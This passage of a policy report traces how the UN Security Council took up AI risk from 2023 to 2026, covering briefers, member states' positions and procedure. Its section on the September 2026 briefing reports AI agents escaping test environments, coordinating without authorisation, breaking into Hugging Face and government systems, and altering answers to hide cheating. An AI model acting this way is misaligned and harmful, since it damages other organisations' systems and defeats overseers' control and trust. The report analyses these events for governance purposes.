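Agreement among the permanent members probably mattered most, although two cases are too few to prove it. In 2014 the United States wanted a meeting, held the Council presidency and was prepared to send troops. Russia objected to the same kind of language that China questioned in 2020, but a two-word change satisfied it. None of the five permanent members had reason to fear being blamed for Ebola. In 2020 China and the United States were arguing over who was responsible for the pandemic, as they might over an AI system built in either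 country. The General Assembly's resolution that April had 188 co-sponsors, but it did not help the Council agree any sooner.

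## What AI experts told the Council from 2023 to 2025

The experts who briefed Security Council members on AI between 2023 and 2025 described a technology that might become dangerous, and none of them needed the Council to act immediately. MSF, by contrast, had asked governments for beds and laboratories during an outbreak that was already killing people.

The Council held three formal meetings on AI in those years, each a signature event of the country holding the presidency. Members also called several Arria-formula meetings, including the three listed here. None of these meetings led to a Council outcome on AI.

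| Date | Type of meeting | President or convenors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Disinformation and hate speech |
| May 2024 | Arria-formula | Switzerland | Uses of AI, especially in peace operations |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal | United States | AI in general |
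| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula | Greece, France, Republic of Korea | AI, peace and security |
| 24 September 2025 | Formal | Republic of Korea | AI, peace and security |

### How the speakers for July 2023 changed

Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, announced the first formal meeting on AI as the centrepiece of Britain's presidency of the Council, according to Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023). The British government was already planning an international AI safety summit for that autumn, and the Council meeting was part of the same campaign.

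On 2 July, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) named two expected speakers from outside the UN: Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Neither spoke. Woodward's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023) named Jack Clark, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

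In her letter, Woodward gave no reason for the change. The new pair still included someone from a leading Western AI developer, and Zeng's post at a state research institute may have made him easy for China to accept. The meeting's date and title stayed the same.

In the concept note attached to the letter, the United Kingdom wrote that many leading experts had warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. But most of the specific dangers it listed were forms of misuse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The United Kingdom asked members how to promote safe AI, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could better monitor the risk that AI would make conflicts worse. It did not ask what the Council should do if people lost control of a system.

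### What Clark and Zeng said

Clark's main message was that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies like his own. He gave two main reasons, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The first was misuse, because a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. The second was unpredictability. He said developers did not understand their own systems and were in effect building engines without knowing the science of combustion. A system might therefore have faults that nobody noticed until it was in use.

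He suggested that diplomats think of AI as a kind of human labour that anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Whoever sells that labour gains political influence, and at the time a few companies sold it.

Clark wanted governments to develop ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and safety flaws, much as employers test people before giving them critical jobs. There were no agreed standards for testing frontier systems, the most capable ones of the time, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did. He argued that rules would fail unless governments could measure what they were regulating.

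This was sensible advice, though Clark had a commercial interest in how the tests were designed. An established company can usually meet a demanding standard more easily than a new competitor can. He also warned of a related danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He did not ask the Council to do anything in particular.

Zeng, who said he was giving his personal view, made the more alarming speech. He told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said that existing systems only process information and have no real understanding, and he saw this as part of the danger. A system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what life and death are, and nobody had found a way to protect people from that. He added that humans had not yet given superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are,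 any practical reason to protect them. He thought a solution might take decades.

In the meantime, he wanted humans to keep control of all weapons that use AI and to make every final decision on nuclear weapons. He also opposed using AI to conduct negotiations between countries, because it might amplify distrust and deception.

Zeng also asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI. He argued that experts would agree more easily on scientific questions and could then help members make decisions. Such a group would have given diplomats the kind of specialist help they lacked when Henderson spoke to them about the Douma attack. None of the fifteen members took up the idea in their statements.

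Secretary-General António Guterres made the most detailed proposals. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board that would report by the end of the year. He also wanted states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that select and kill people without human control.

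Guterres said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models were already available to the public, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field. He also said that the creators of AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks.

### How members replied

Several members raised the risk of losing control of AI. Mozambique warned that AI might be advancing too fast for people to control it safely, and Ecuador asked how people could make sure that AI would serve them and not destroy them. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted countries to set up ways to warn about and respond to risks, and to make sure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also accused unnamed developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. China would have to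 work with the governments it was criticizing to stop a dangerous system in a future AI emergency.

The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke mainly about the misuse of AI by people and governments. He said no state should use it to censor or repress people, and he promoted an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He welcomed further Council talks on when and how to act against such misuse, but did not respond to Guterres's idea of a new UN body.

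Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy doubted that the Council should discuss AI. He said that the United Kingdom had offered no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, and that scientists would probably need years to establish what the risks were. He opposed any international body with power over national governments.

Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace and security. It answered that AI could pose certain threats, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He nevertheless told the Council that the link between AI and international peace and security was "somewhat artificial" and that the AI agreed with him.

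Brazil made a better case for caution. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, said that people had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and that the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion. But he said the Council should be "vigilant and ready to respond to any incidents involving the use of AI". Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership to help develop principles.

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it threatened human existence, but he did not say who would judge the evidence.

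The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes, and the Council adopted no text. Britain does not seem to have sought one, since Security Council Report had expected no outcome. Russia's objections would have made a text hard to get anyway.

### The informal meetings

AI had come up at an Arria-formula meeting two years before Clark and Zeng spoke. China, Kenya and Mexico convened that meeting, on emerging technologies, in May 2021, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In July 2023 Zhang told the Council that the 2021 meeting had first brought technologies such as AI to its attention.

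In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal meeting focused on how AI affects disinformation and hate speech. Both had raised the problem in July, when Albania's ambassador described how fabricated images and videos could undermine trust in democracy and the Emirati minister asked for ways to stop AI tools from spreading hatred and disinformation. Both countries left the Council at the end of December, so they could not turn the discussion into a Council text themselves in the new year.

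Switzerland took a more optimistic approach in May 2024, when it held an Arria-formula meeting on how AI could help the UN carry out the Council's decisions, especially in peace operations. It had also worked with the Geneva-based organisation DiploFoundation on an AI tool for searching and analysing records of Council meetings.

That October, during its Council presidency, Switzerland also held a formal briefing on science and security. This did lead to a presidential statement, in which the Council said it would take account of relevant scientific advances more systematically. Even Russia accepted this general promise, but it did not create a group of advisers or a procedure for hearing an urgent warning.

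The Arria-formula meeting of 4 April 2025 has the clearest link to a later formal meeting. Greece, France and the Republic of Korea convened it, and the Republic of Korea then chose AI for its main event as Council president in September. At that event the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the debate built on the April meeting. The April meeting produced no Council text, but it let the Republic of Korea try out the subject among colleagues before its presidency.

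### December 2024: reassurance from Meta

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024, seventeen months after the first. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) lists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li as the outside briefers. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Li was a computer scientist at Stanford University and a member of Guterres's scientific advisory board. She spoke by video link, according to the United Nations.

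LeCun took almost the opposite view to Zeng, telling the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had been "overblown", and that existing systems could not really reason or plan. He expected more capable systems to arrive, probably over the next decade or two, but said they "will do our bidding and remain under our control" because developers would build in guardrails. He compared the guardrails to laws that nobody could break, but did not explain how developers would make them that reliable.

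LeCun was more worried about who would own the technology. He expected AI systems to select most of the information people see, and said that many governments could not accept a handful of companies controlling it. He proposed open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He asked governments to help train a free model on computers in many parts of the world, and to align their rules so they did not hinder open-source development. Meta would have benefited from such rules, since it was already giving away its Llama models, which LeCun said users had downloaded 650 million times.

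Li also thought that AI was concentrated in too few companies and countries, but her solution was public funding. She proposed an international research institute, with centres in several countries, to do scientific work and set standards for responsible AI. She called for more research into how serious the risks of bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems were, but did not discuss loss of control.

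Hwang Joon-kook, the South Korean ambassador, warned that future threats could come from AI being "out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. South Korea later chose the briefers for the next formal meeting.

Blinken said that Council members should use their collective power to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He also announced progress on the kind of testing Clark had asked for. The month before, the United States had launched a network of government AI safety institutes, whose researchers were working on common ways to test AI systems. The network operated outside the Council, and Blinken did not credit the 2023 briefing with inspiring it.

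China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted AI to remain under control and the UN to be the main channel for governing it. He opposed rules written by small groups of countries. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagreed on almost everything else about AI, but Fu and Blinken both welcomed their presidents' recent agreement that humans should control decisions on nuclear weapons.

The Council again adopted nothing, and Russia repeated that it was the wrong place to discuss AI. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that governments had recently outlined how the UN would deal with AI and that their plan did not include the Council. He spent much of his speech on American trade policy, including sanctions against the Russian facial recognition company NtechLab.

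### September 2025: a warning about losing control

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired the third formal meeting on 24 September 2025, while many world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It was an open debate, so countries outside the Council could speak too. The debate continued the next day, and the recordings of the two sessions last just over six hours.

The first outside briefer was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by more than 100 independent experts. Bengio said that if recent trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

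Bengio described three risks:

- **Concentration of power:** a few companies, countries or individuals could use advanced AI to gain an economic, political or military advantage over everyone else.
- **Malicious use:** AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or persuade people of falsehoods.
- **Misalignment:** AI systems could act against people's intentions or society's rules, and in the extreme case people could lose control of them.

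Bengio's argument about misalignment was that scientists did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions and never harm people, a problem that already affected the best existing systems. If companies kept making these systems more capable without solving it, AI might eventually "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control". Some companies were also using AI to speed up AI research, which could leave less time to find a solution. Bengio did not claim that this outcome was likely, but he said governments should plan for even a small chance of it because it would put all of humanity at risk.

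LeCun had relied on guardrails, but Bengio argued that nobody yet knew how to make them dependable. The two men spoke nine months apart, so no diplomat could ask one to answer the other. Bengio had the better argument on this point, because LeCun had made a prediction without giving the Council a method for achieving it. LeCun's reassurance that AI could not really reason or plan also soon became outdated. By September 2025, British Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy was telling the Council that AI was better at mathematics and diagnosis than almost any human expert.

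Bengio asked for much more research on safe AI and for technical ways to check whether countries were keeping their agreements. He compared these to the methods used to verify nuclear treaties and said researchers were working on versions for software and hardware. He also supported international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, which he and about 200 others had called for that week. He wanted governments to see and control more of what companies were doing. He was addressing governments in general and did not propose a particular Council decision.

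The other briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, was mainly concerned about exclusion. Most developers were trying to improve AI by using more data and computing power, which only a few companies could afford. She wanted governments to fund research into smaller systems that learn from less data, to share computers and data sets with poorer countries, and to make AI work properly in more languages. Most countries could support her requests more easily than Bengio's, because many were asking for the same things.

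### A change in Washington

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, rejected much of what the United States had said under Joe Biden nine months earlier. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI governance, he told the Council. He offered allies American AI technology instead of common rules. He also listed a fixation on "so-called existential risk" among the obstacles to progress, so experts giving warnings like Bengio's now had to persuade a permanent member that had publicly objected to such concerns.

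Russia, by contrast, had become more worried about the dangers of AI, but its view of the Council had not changed. Its representative said that nobody fully understood the risks of AI and that a race to develop it without enough attention to safety could threaten humanity's future. But he argued that Western countries had too many seats on the Council and might use them to impose rules that protected their technological lead. He preferred UN bodies in which all countries could take part.

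China was more welcoming. Vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable" and said AI must remain under human control. He too wanted the UN as a whole to lead, and complained about trade barriers.

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace and security. Regular briefings would have given future warnings a fixed place in the Council's calendar. But *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025) states that the aim of the debate was to exchange views, and the Council made no decision afterwards.

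The General Assembly had already gone further in August 2025, when it set the terms for a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity, and for a yearly dialogue among governments on how to govern the technology. The panel presents its annual report at that dialogue, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The panel resembles the expert group Zeng had wanted, but it was not designed to advise the Security Council, and its yearly schedule would be of little help in an emergency.

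### Who got invited, and why

Zeng spoke of extinction in 2023, LeCun dismissed the idea in 2024, and Bengio returned to it in 2025, so the warnings did not become steadily more alarming. This probably reflects the priorities of the countries that held the Council presidency and chose the speakers more than scientific opinion. Britain was preparing a safety summit, the United States was home to Meta and other large AI companies, and South Korea had already raised loss of control.

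After Zeng, all the outside briefers at the formal meetings worked in the United States or Canada. None of the six worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although many speakers complained that AI was leaving poorer countries behind. Clark represented a company in 2023 and LeCun worked for one in 2024, but both briefers in 2025 were professors.

### What kind of precedent July 2023 set

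People often describe the July 2023 meeting as a precedent for hearing from AI companies, and in one sense it was. The co-founder of a leading AI developer spoke about his own industry at a formal meeting, and no member objected to the invitation. Even Russia, which disliked the choice of forum, thanked the briefers and did not force a procedural vote. LeCun's appearance the following year suggests members had accepted the practice.

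Rule 39 already allowed such an invitation. Clark's appearance showed that members were willing to use the rule for an AI company when the president had planned the meeting in advance and there was no crisis. Britain had publicised the event more than two weeks beforehand, and members had time to prepare their speeches. Clark criticised the industry in general, so no government had to defend a particular company.

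Britain could replace Hassabis and Lee within two weeks because the meeting was about a broad subject that many people could have explained. In an emergency, an engineer who had found a dangerous fault in an AI system would be much harder to replace. The engineer's company, or the government of the country where it was based, might not want the Council to hear about the fault.

Brazil's statement may be more useful to such a person than Clark's invitation. Brazil did not want the Council to become the main forum for AI but still expected members to respond to an incident. A government trying to arrange an urgent briefing could quote that statement to other sceptics, although Brazil left the Council at the end of 2023.

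## The September 2026 briefing on losing control of AI

In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council what AI systems might do if recent trends continued. He returned on 23 September 2026 to describe incidents that had already happened. That summer, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had got out of companies' test environments and into other organisations' computers. Three company heads briefed the Council with him, including those of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the best-known incident, and Hugging Face, the company those agents had broken into.

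### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed-off test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, an average of one every 25 seconds.

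There had been earlier cases. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents played a part in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public material. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

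Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the damage was slight compared with that of the wars on the Council's agenda. The incidents mattered because the agents had done things their developers did not want, and because the test environments OpenAI had built to contain them had failed.

As the new session of the General Assembly opened in September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on agents. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how a "swarm" of OpenAI's agents had left their test environments, coordinated with one another without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face. Diplomats now had an account from a UN body as well as from the companies. WHO gave them a similar account of Ebola in 2014, but its emergency declaration was itself a warning, whereas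 the panel's brief came out at least a month after the intrusion had ended.

### From the intrusion to the Council chamber

The table counts from the first and last day of the month for each of the three incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the Council meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May | Incident at RubyGems | 115–145 before |
| June | OpenAI agent enters an Australian government website | 85–114 before |
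| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 54–84 before |
| Late August | French foreign minister calls for oversight of AI | 23–33 before |
| 2 September | Council members hold an informal interactive dialogue on uses of AI | 21 before |
| September, as the General Assembly opens | UN scientific panel publishes its brief on agents | 22 or fewer before |
| 14 September | French diplomatic source announces a Council meeting | 9 before |
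| 23 September | Council meets; Australia discloses the June intrusion | 0 |
| 18 November | New Council expert group on technology meets for the first time | 56 after |
| 24 November | Council debates AI and drones | 62 after |

The French announcement came 45 to 75 days after the Hugging Face intrusion. The public had probably known about the intrusion for at least two weeks by then, because the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had responded in late August to serious incidents that summer. He called on governments to evaluate AI models before release, monitor them afterwards and share information about incidents.

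The Australian case took much longer to become public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it to reporters in New York on the day the Council met, 85 to 114 days after it happened, so it cannot have been a public reason for calling the meeting. It would have been a good reason, because an American company's software had entered another country's government database, apparently without anyone intending it to.

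On 14 September a French diplomatic source told journalists that the Council should meet on AI and security during the General Assembly the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. France wanted to discuss the "existential threat" that AI might pose to humanity and noted that several heads of AI companies had voiced concerns themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked companies that month to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not.

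The briefing took place in late September because France held the Council presidency that month and foreign ministers were already in New York. South Korea had held its AI debate in the same week a year earlier. France had also promoted several other international discussions on AI, so it might have held a meeting even without the summer's incidents and the warnings from company heads, but these gave it a more urgent subject and better-known speakers.

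The interval of 54 to 84 days is a poor measure of how fast the Council can react. It is shorter than the 90 days between MSF's warning about Ebola and the Council's meeting in 2014, but only because the incidents happened to come in the months before a suitable week. If the agents had broken out in October, France could not have used its Council presidency to arrange a meeting. Even the nine days between the announcement and the meeting were longer than the whole intrusion at Hugging Face.

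Council members discussed AI once between July and the September briefing. On 2 September they held an informal interactive dialogue on how AI could help to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Members had presumably planned it around the UN's own work before the summer's events, and they did not discuss the urgent part of the subject.

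### How many AI meetings came before

Sources disagree about how new the September briefing was. Zhang (2026) wrote in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, that the Council had formally put AI on its agenda only once before, in 2023.

UN records show three formal Security Council meetings devoted to AI before the French briefing. The UN press release *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* calls the July 2023 meeting the first on the subject. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) counts the US meeting in December 2024 as the second. South Korea held the third in September 2025. The French briefing, the fourth, was the Council's 10,228th meeting, according to 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), which cites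 the Council's schedule.

Security Council Report described the briefing as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That description is fair, because although speakers had raised loss of control at all three earlier meetings, they did so alongside disinformation, military uses, the digital divide and many other topics.

### The invitations to DeepSeek and Moonshot

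The day before the meeting, Reuters reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, would speak (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). One of Reuters' two sources said that DeepSeek, its Chinese competitor Moonshot and several other Chinese companies had received invitations. The source did not expect DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to attend in person, and warned that plans could change at the last minute.

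Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, the two Chinese companies, appears to have briefed the Council. On 22 September, a French official gave the press a list of four briefers that included no Chinese company, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Some Chinese media were still expecting DeepSeek and Moonshot on the 23rd. But 尚 and 谭's report from the UN for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), named only the four people on the French list as invited speakers.

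It is unclear why DeepSeek and Moonshot stayed away. They had not answered Reuters' questions, and they may have had too little time to prepare or political reasons not to attend. In July, Chinese technology companies had refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip, which observers took as a sign of growing caution in Beijing, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models at the time, and a Moonshot representative would have been on the same list of speakers at the Council as Anthropic's chief executive.

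The diplomats heard only about accidents at American companies, and nobody from a Chinese company was there to tell them whether similar things had happened in China. Only China's ambassador presented the country's position, and the ambassador had less reason to volunteer bad news about Chinese products.

### What the four briefers said

Bengio was now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Council that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other computers and altered answers to hide their cheating. He said a person who did the same things would be committing crimes. He added that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution.

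He also addressed the companies' usual excuse, that none of them can slow down unless the others do. He said that the race was the product of choices, and that the companies that claimed they would slow down if they could were able to. Altman and Amodei were due to speak right after him. His argument is stronger against the companies as a group than against any one of them, since a company that stopped alone might only lose its customers to a competitor. But those that had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown could at least have tried to agree on one.

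Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each briefer asked for. Bengio named the same three dangers as in 2025: misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. This time he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared incident-reporting system, licences for frontier AI, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. These requests come closer than his earlier ones to something a government could start on within months.

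Altman attended in person and told members that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. Companies gather such evidence partly through evaluations, and OpenAI's agents had escaped during one. A rule requiring evidence would therefore need a second rule on how to run the tests.

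He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how risky they are, and for a quick, accurate way to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and other vital services to warn one another of new weaknesses.

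Amodei spoke by video link. He said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and that he worried about people using it to make biological weapons and about systems improving faster than their developers could control them. He proposed that countries start with narrow agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then build ways to evaluate frontier systems and verify each other's promises. He also proposed global standards for testing models and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

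The first of these is easy to support, since a treaty already bans biological weapons. Verification would be much harder. Jack Clark had told the Council in July 2023 that there were no agreed standards for common tests. He and Amodei both co-founded Anthropic, which was making much the same request three years later.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who also spoke by video, had the most direct experience of the speakers. He told members that AI agents had attacked the company but that, "more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI". He said the company had relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. This complicates the case for tighter safeguards, since restrictions that stop an attacker may also stop a victim from getting urgent help.

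Delangue thought the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI. Attackers might have better systems than the people they attack, and a few companies or countries might get far ahead of the rest. He wanted companies to stop keeping increasingly capable systems entirely to themselves, and suggested requiring them to share full agent traces, which record what an agent did at each step. He also warned against frightening stories that treat AI like a person or a film villain.

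Although they disagreed about how alarmed to be, all four wanted companies or governments to disclose incidents more fully. Delangue's version would help outside experts most, because with full traces a specialist could check a company's account of an accident without having to trust the company. At the 2020 meeting on Douma, diplomats could not check Ian Henderson's claims because neither they nor he had all the evidence. But full traces would contain commercial secrets, and attackers might learn from them, so governments would probably have to limit who could read them.

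Bengio's common definition of an incident would have to come first, however. If each company decides what counts, some will report a brief unauthorised connection and others will report only incidents that cause serious damage.

Xinhua's account includes no request for a specific decision by the Council. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards "through the U.N. Security Council", but the measures they listed would need negotiations, technical bodies and national laws.

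### Were the companies promoting themselves?

Bengio told the Council that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful.

The speeches gave such critics some material. Amodei told the Council about a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced, which he said might be a new way of editing genes and useful in gene therapy. Xinhua's account of his speech mentions this discovery but not the four cases in which Anthropic's own models had reached outside systems. Delangue urged countries to use more open-source AI, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing such models. One of Altman's three principles for AI, empowering individuals to realise their potential, resembled advertising copy.

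Bengio answered that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have confirmed it. He is clearly right about the July intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible, and Hugging Face, the victim, published its own record of what they did. Australia's government disclosed the June case. Few companies would break into a competitor's or a government's computers for publicity. The scientific panel's brief is weaker confirmation because Bengio co-chairs the panel.

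But the objection also applies to Bengio's claim that the dangers were "real and imminent", a judgement about the future that the incidents support but do not prove. They show that agents can escape from tests and act against instructions for days, but not that people had permanently lost the ability to stop them, and Hugging Face successfully defended itself.

The companies' interests matter more in judging the proposed solutions. Common testing standards may suit large developers that can afford to meet them, and open-source rules would suit Hugging Face. A diplomat could reasonably accept the briefers' account of July and still ask someone else how to regulate AI. Bengio was the only briefer who did not head an AI company, and none of the four came from a government regulator or a testing institute.

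### How the governments answered

Barrot chaired the meeting and argued for the Council's involvement. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it was making expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its concept note covered both malicious use and loss of control. The argument about expertise fits malicious use better than loss of control, since the agents in July had not been helping a terrorist or a hostile state.

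Barrot said that people's ability to understand, assess and control AI had to keep pace with its development. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He asked countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a worldwide system for governing AI.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported him. He said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to make AI companies more transparent and to get better at preventing accidents. But his main plan was for another forum, the G20 group of large economies. The United Kingdom will seek a single set of global safety standards there when it leads the group in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

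The United States rejected the idea of common rules. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" the development of AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council much the same in September 2025, before any of the incidents. Before the meeting, President Donald Trump had called the claim that AI could destroy humanity a hoax on 14 September, the day of the French announcement, and had said on 22 September that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

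China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. He said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and criticised "us-vs.-them" cliques and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also promoted open-source models, as Chinese companies do.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant, above all, keeping it under human control. Each state should decide on such controls for itself, he said, and any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. This was close to what Russia had said in 2023, so the summer's incidents do not seem to have changed its position either.

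The permanent members disagreed less about the facts than about institutions. None of the five is reported to have denied that the July intrusion happened, and Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom all wanted people to stay in control of AI. That same week, as President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington, the United States and China were discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents, but only bilaterally. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

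### What the Council has done since

Press reports of the meeting mention no resolution, presidential statement or press statement, and the American position made any of these unlikely. A short press statement asking states to share information about AI incidents might still have been possible, since even the United States was negotiating with China about this, but France does not appear to have sought one.

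Council members agree more easily on technology when it is part of an older subject. On 11 September, twelve days before the AI briefing, the Council was set to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had been tense, partly because of new language on technology, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues. But terrorism has been on the Council's agenda for decades, and the diplomats only had to add AI to a long list of tools that militants use.

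The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, the most concrete development since September. Yi Zeng had asked in 2023 for a working group on AI, and *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, listed the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among the Council's weaknesses on AI. According to the same paper, the permanent members would not agree to a new formal body. An informal group may have been a way around this.

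The experts in the new group may not be AI specialists. In the Council's older informal expert group, on women, peace and security, the experts are mostly diplomats from members' missions who follow the subject. If the new group works the same way, it could still be useful, because those diplomats would learn enough about AI to recognise a serious warning and would know whom to call. It is unclear whether the September briefing led to the group or members had already planned it.

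On 24 November, under Latvia's presidency, the Council held a debate on how AI and drones are changing war. According to that day's *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and that members had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. The week before, about 100 countries had tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023, Guterres had asked the Council for such a treaty by 2026.

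Autonomous weapons are a more familiar subject for the Council than agents that escape from a company's tests. Armies use drones in wars that members already discuss, and there is usually a state to hold responsible. *Aware but Unwired* similarly argues that the Council's design assumes members can identify actors and attribute conduct to them. In July everyone knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but there was no hostile government behind them and no conflict to settle. Members had no standard response to this kind of accident.

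Governments already pay attention to AI. In the General Assembly's debate that September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, compared with five speeches four years earlier. At the September briefing, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned the Council that hesitating today must not lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia took over the Council presidency in December but did not choose AI as a subject for its debates.

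## Bringing an urgent AI warning to the Council

The Council has no special procedure for an AI emergency, so a researcher who finds that an AI system is spreading out of control has to find a government willing to use the ordinary procedures. The researcher may have only a folder of logs and a few days, and has to decide quickly how much to reveal. France, by contrast, held the September 2026 briefing at a convenient time, when the July intrusion was already public.

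### What to show, and to whom

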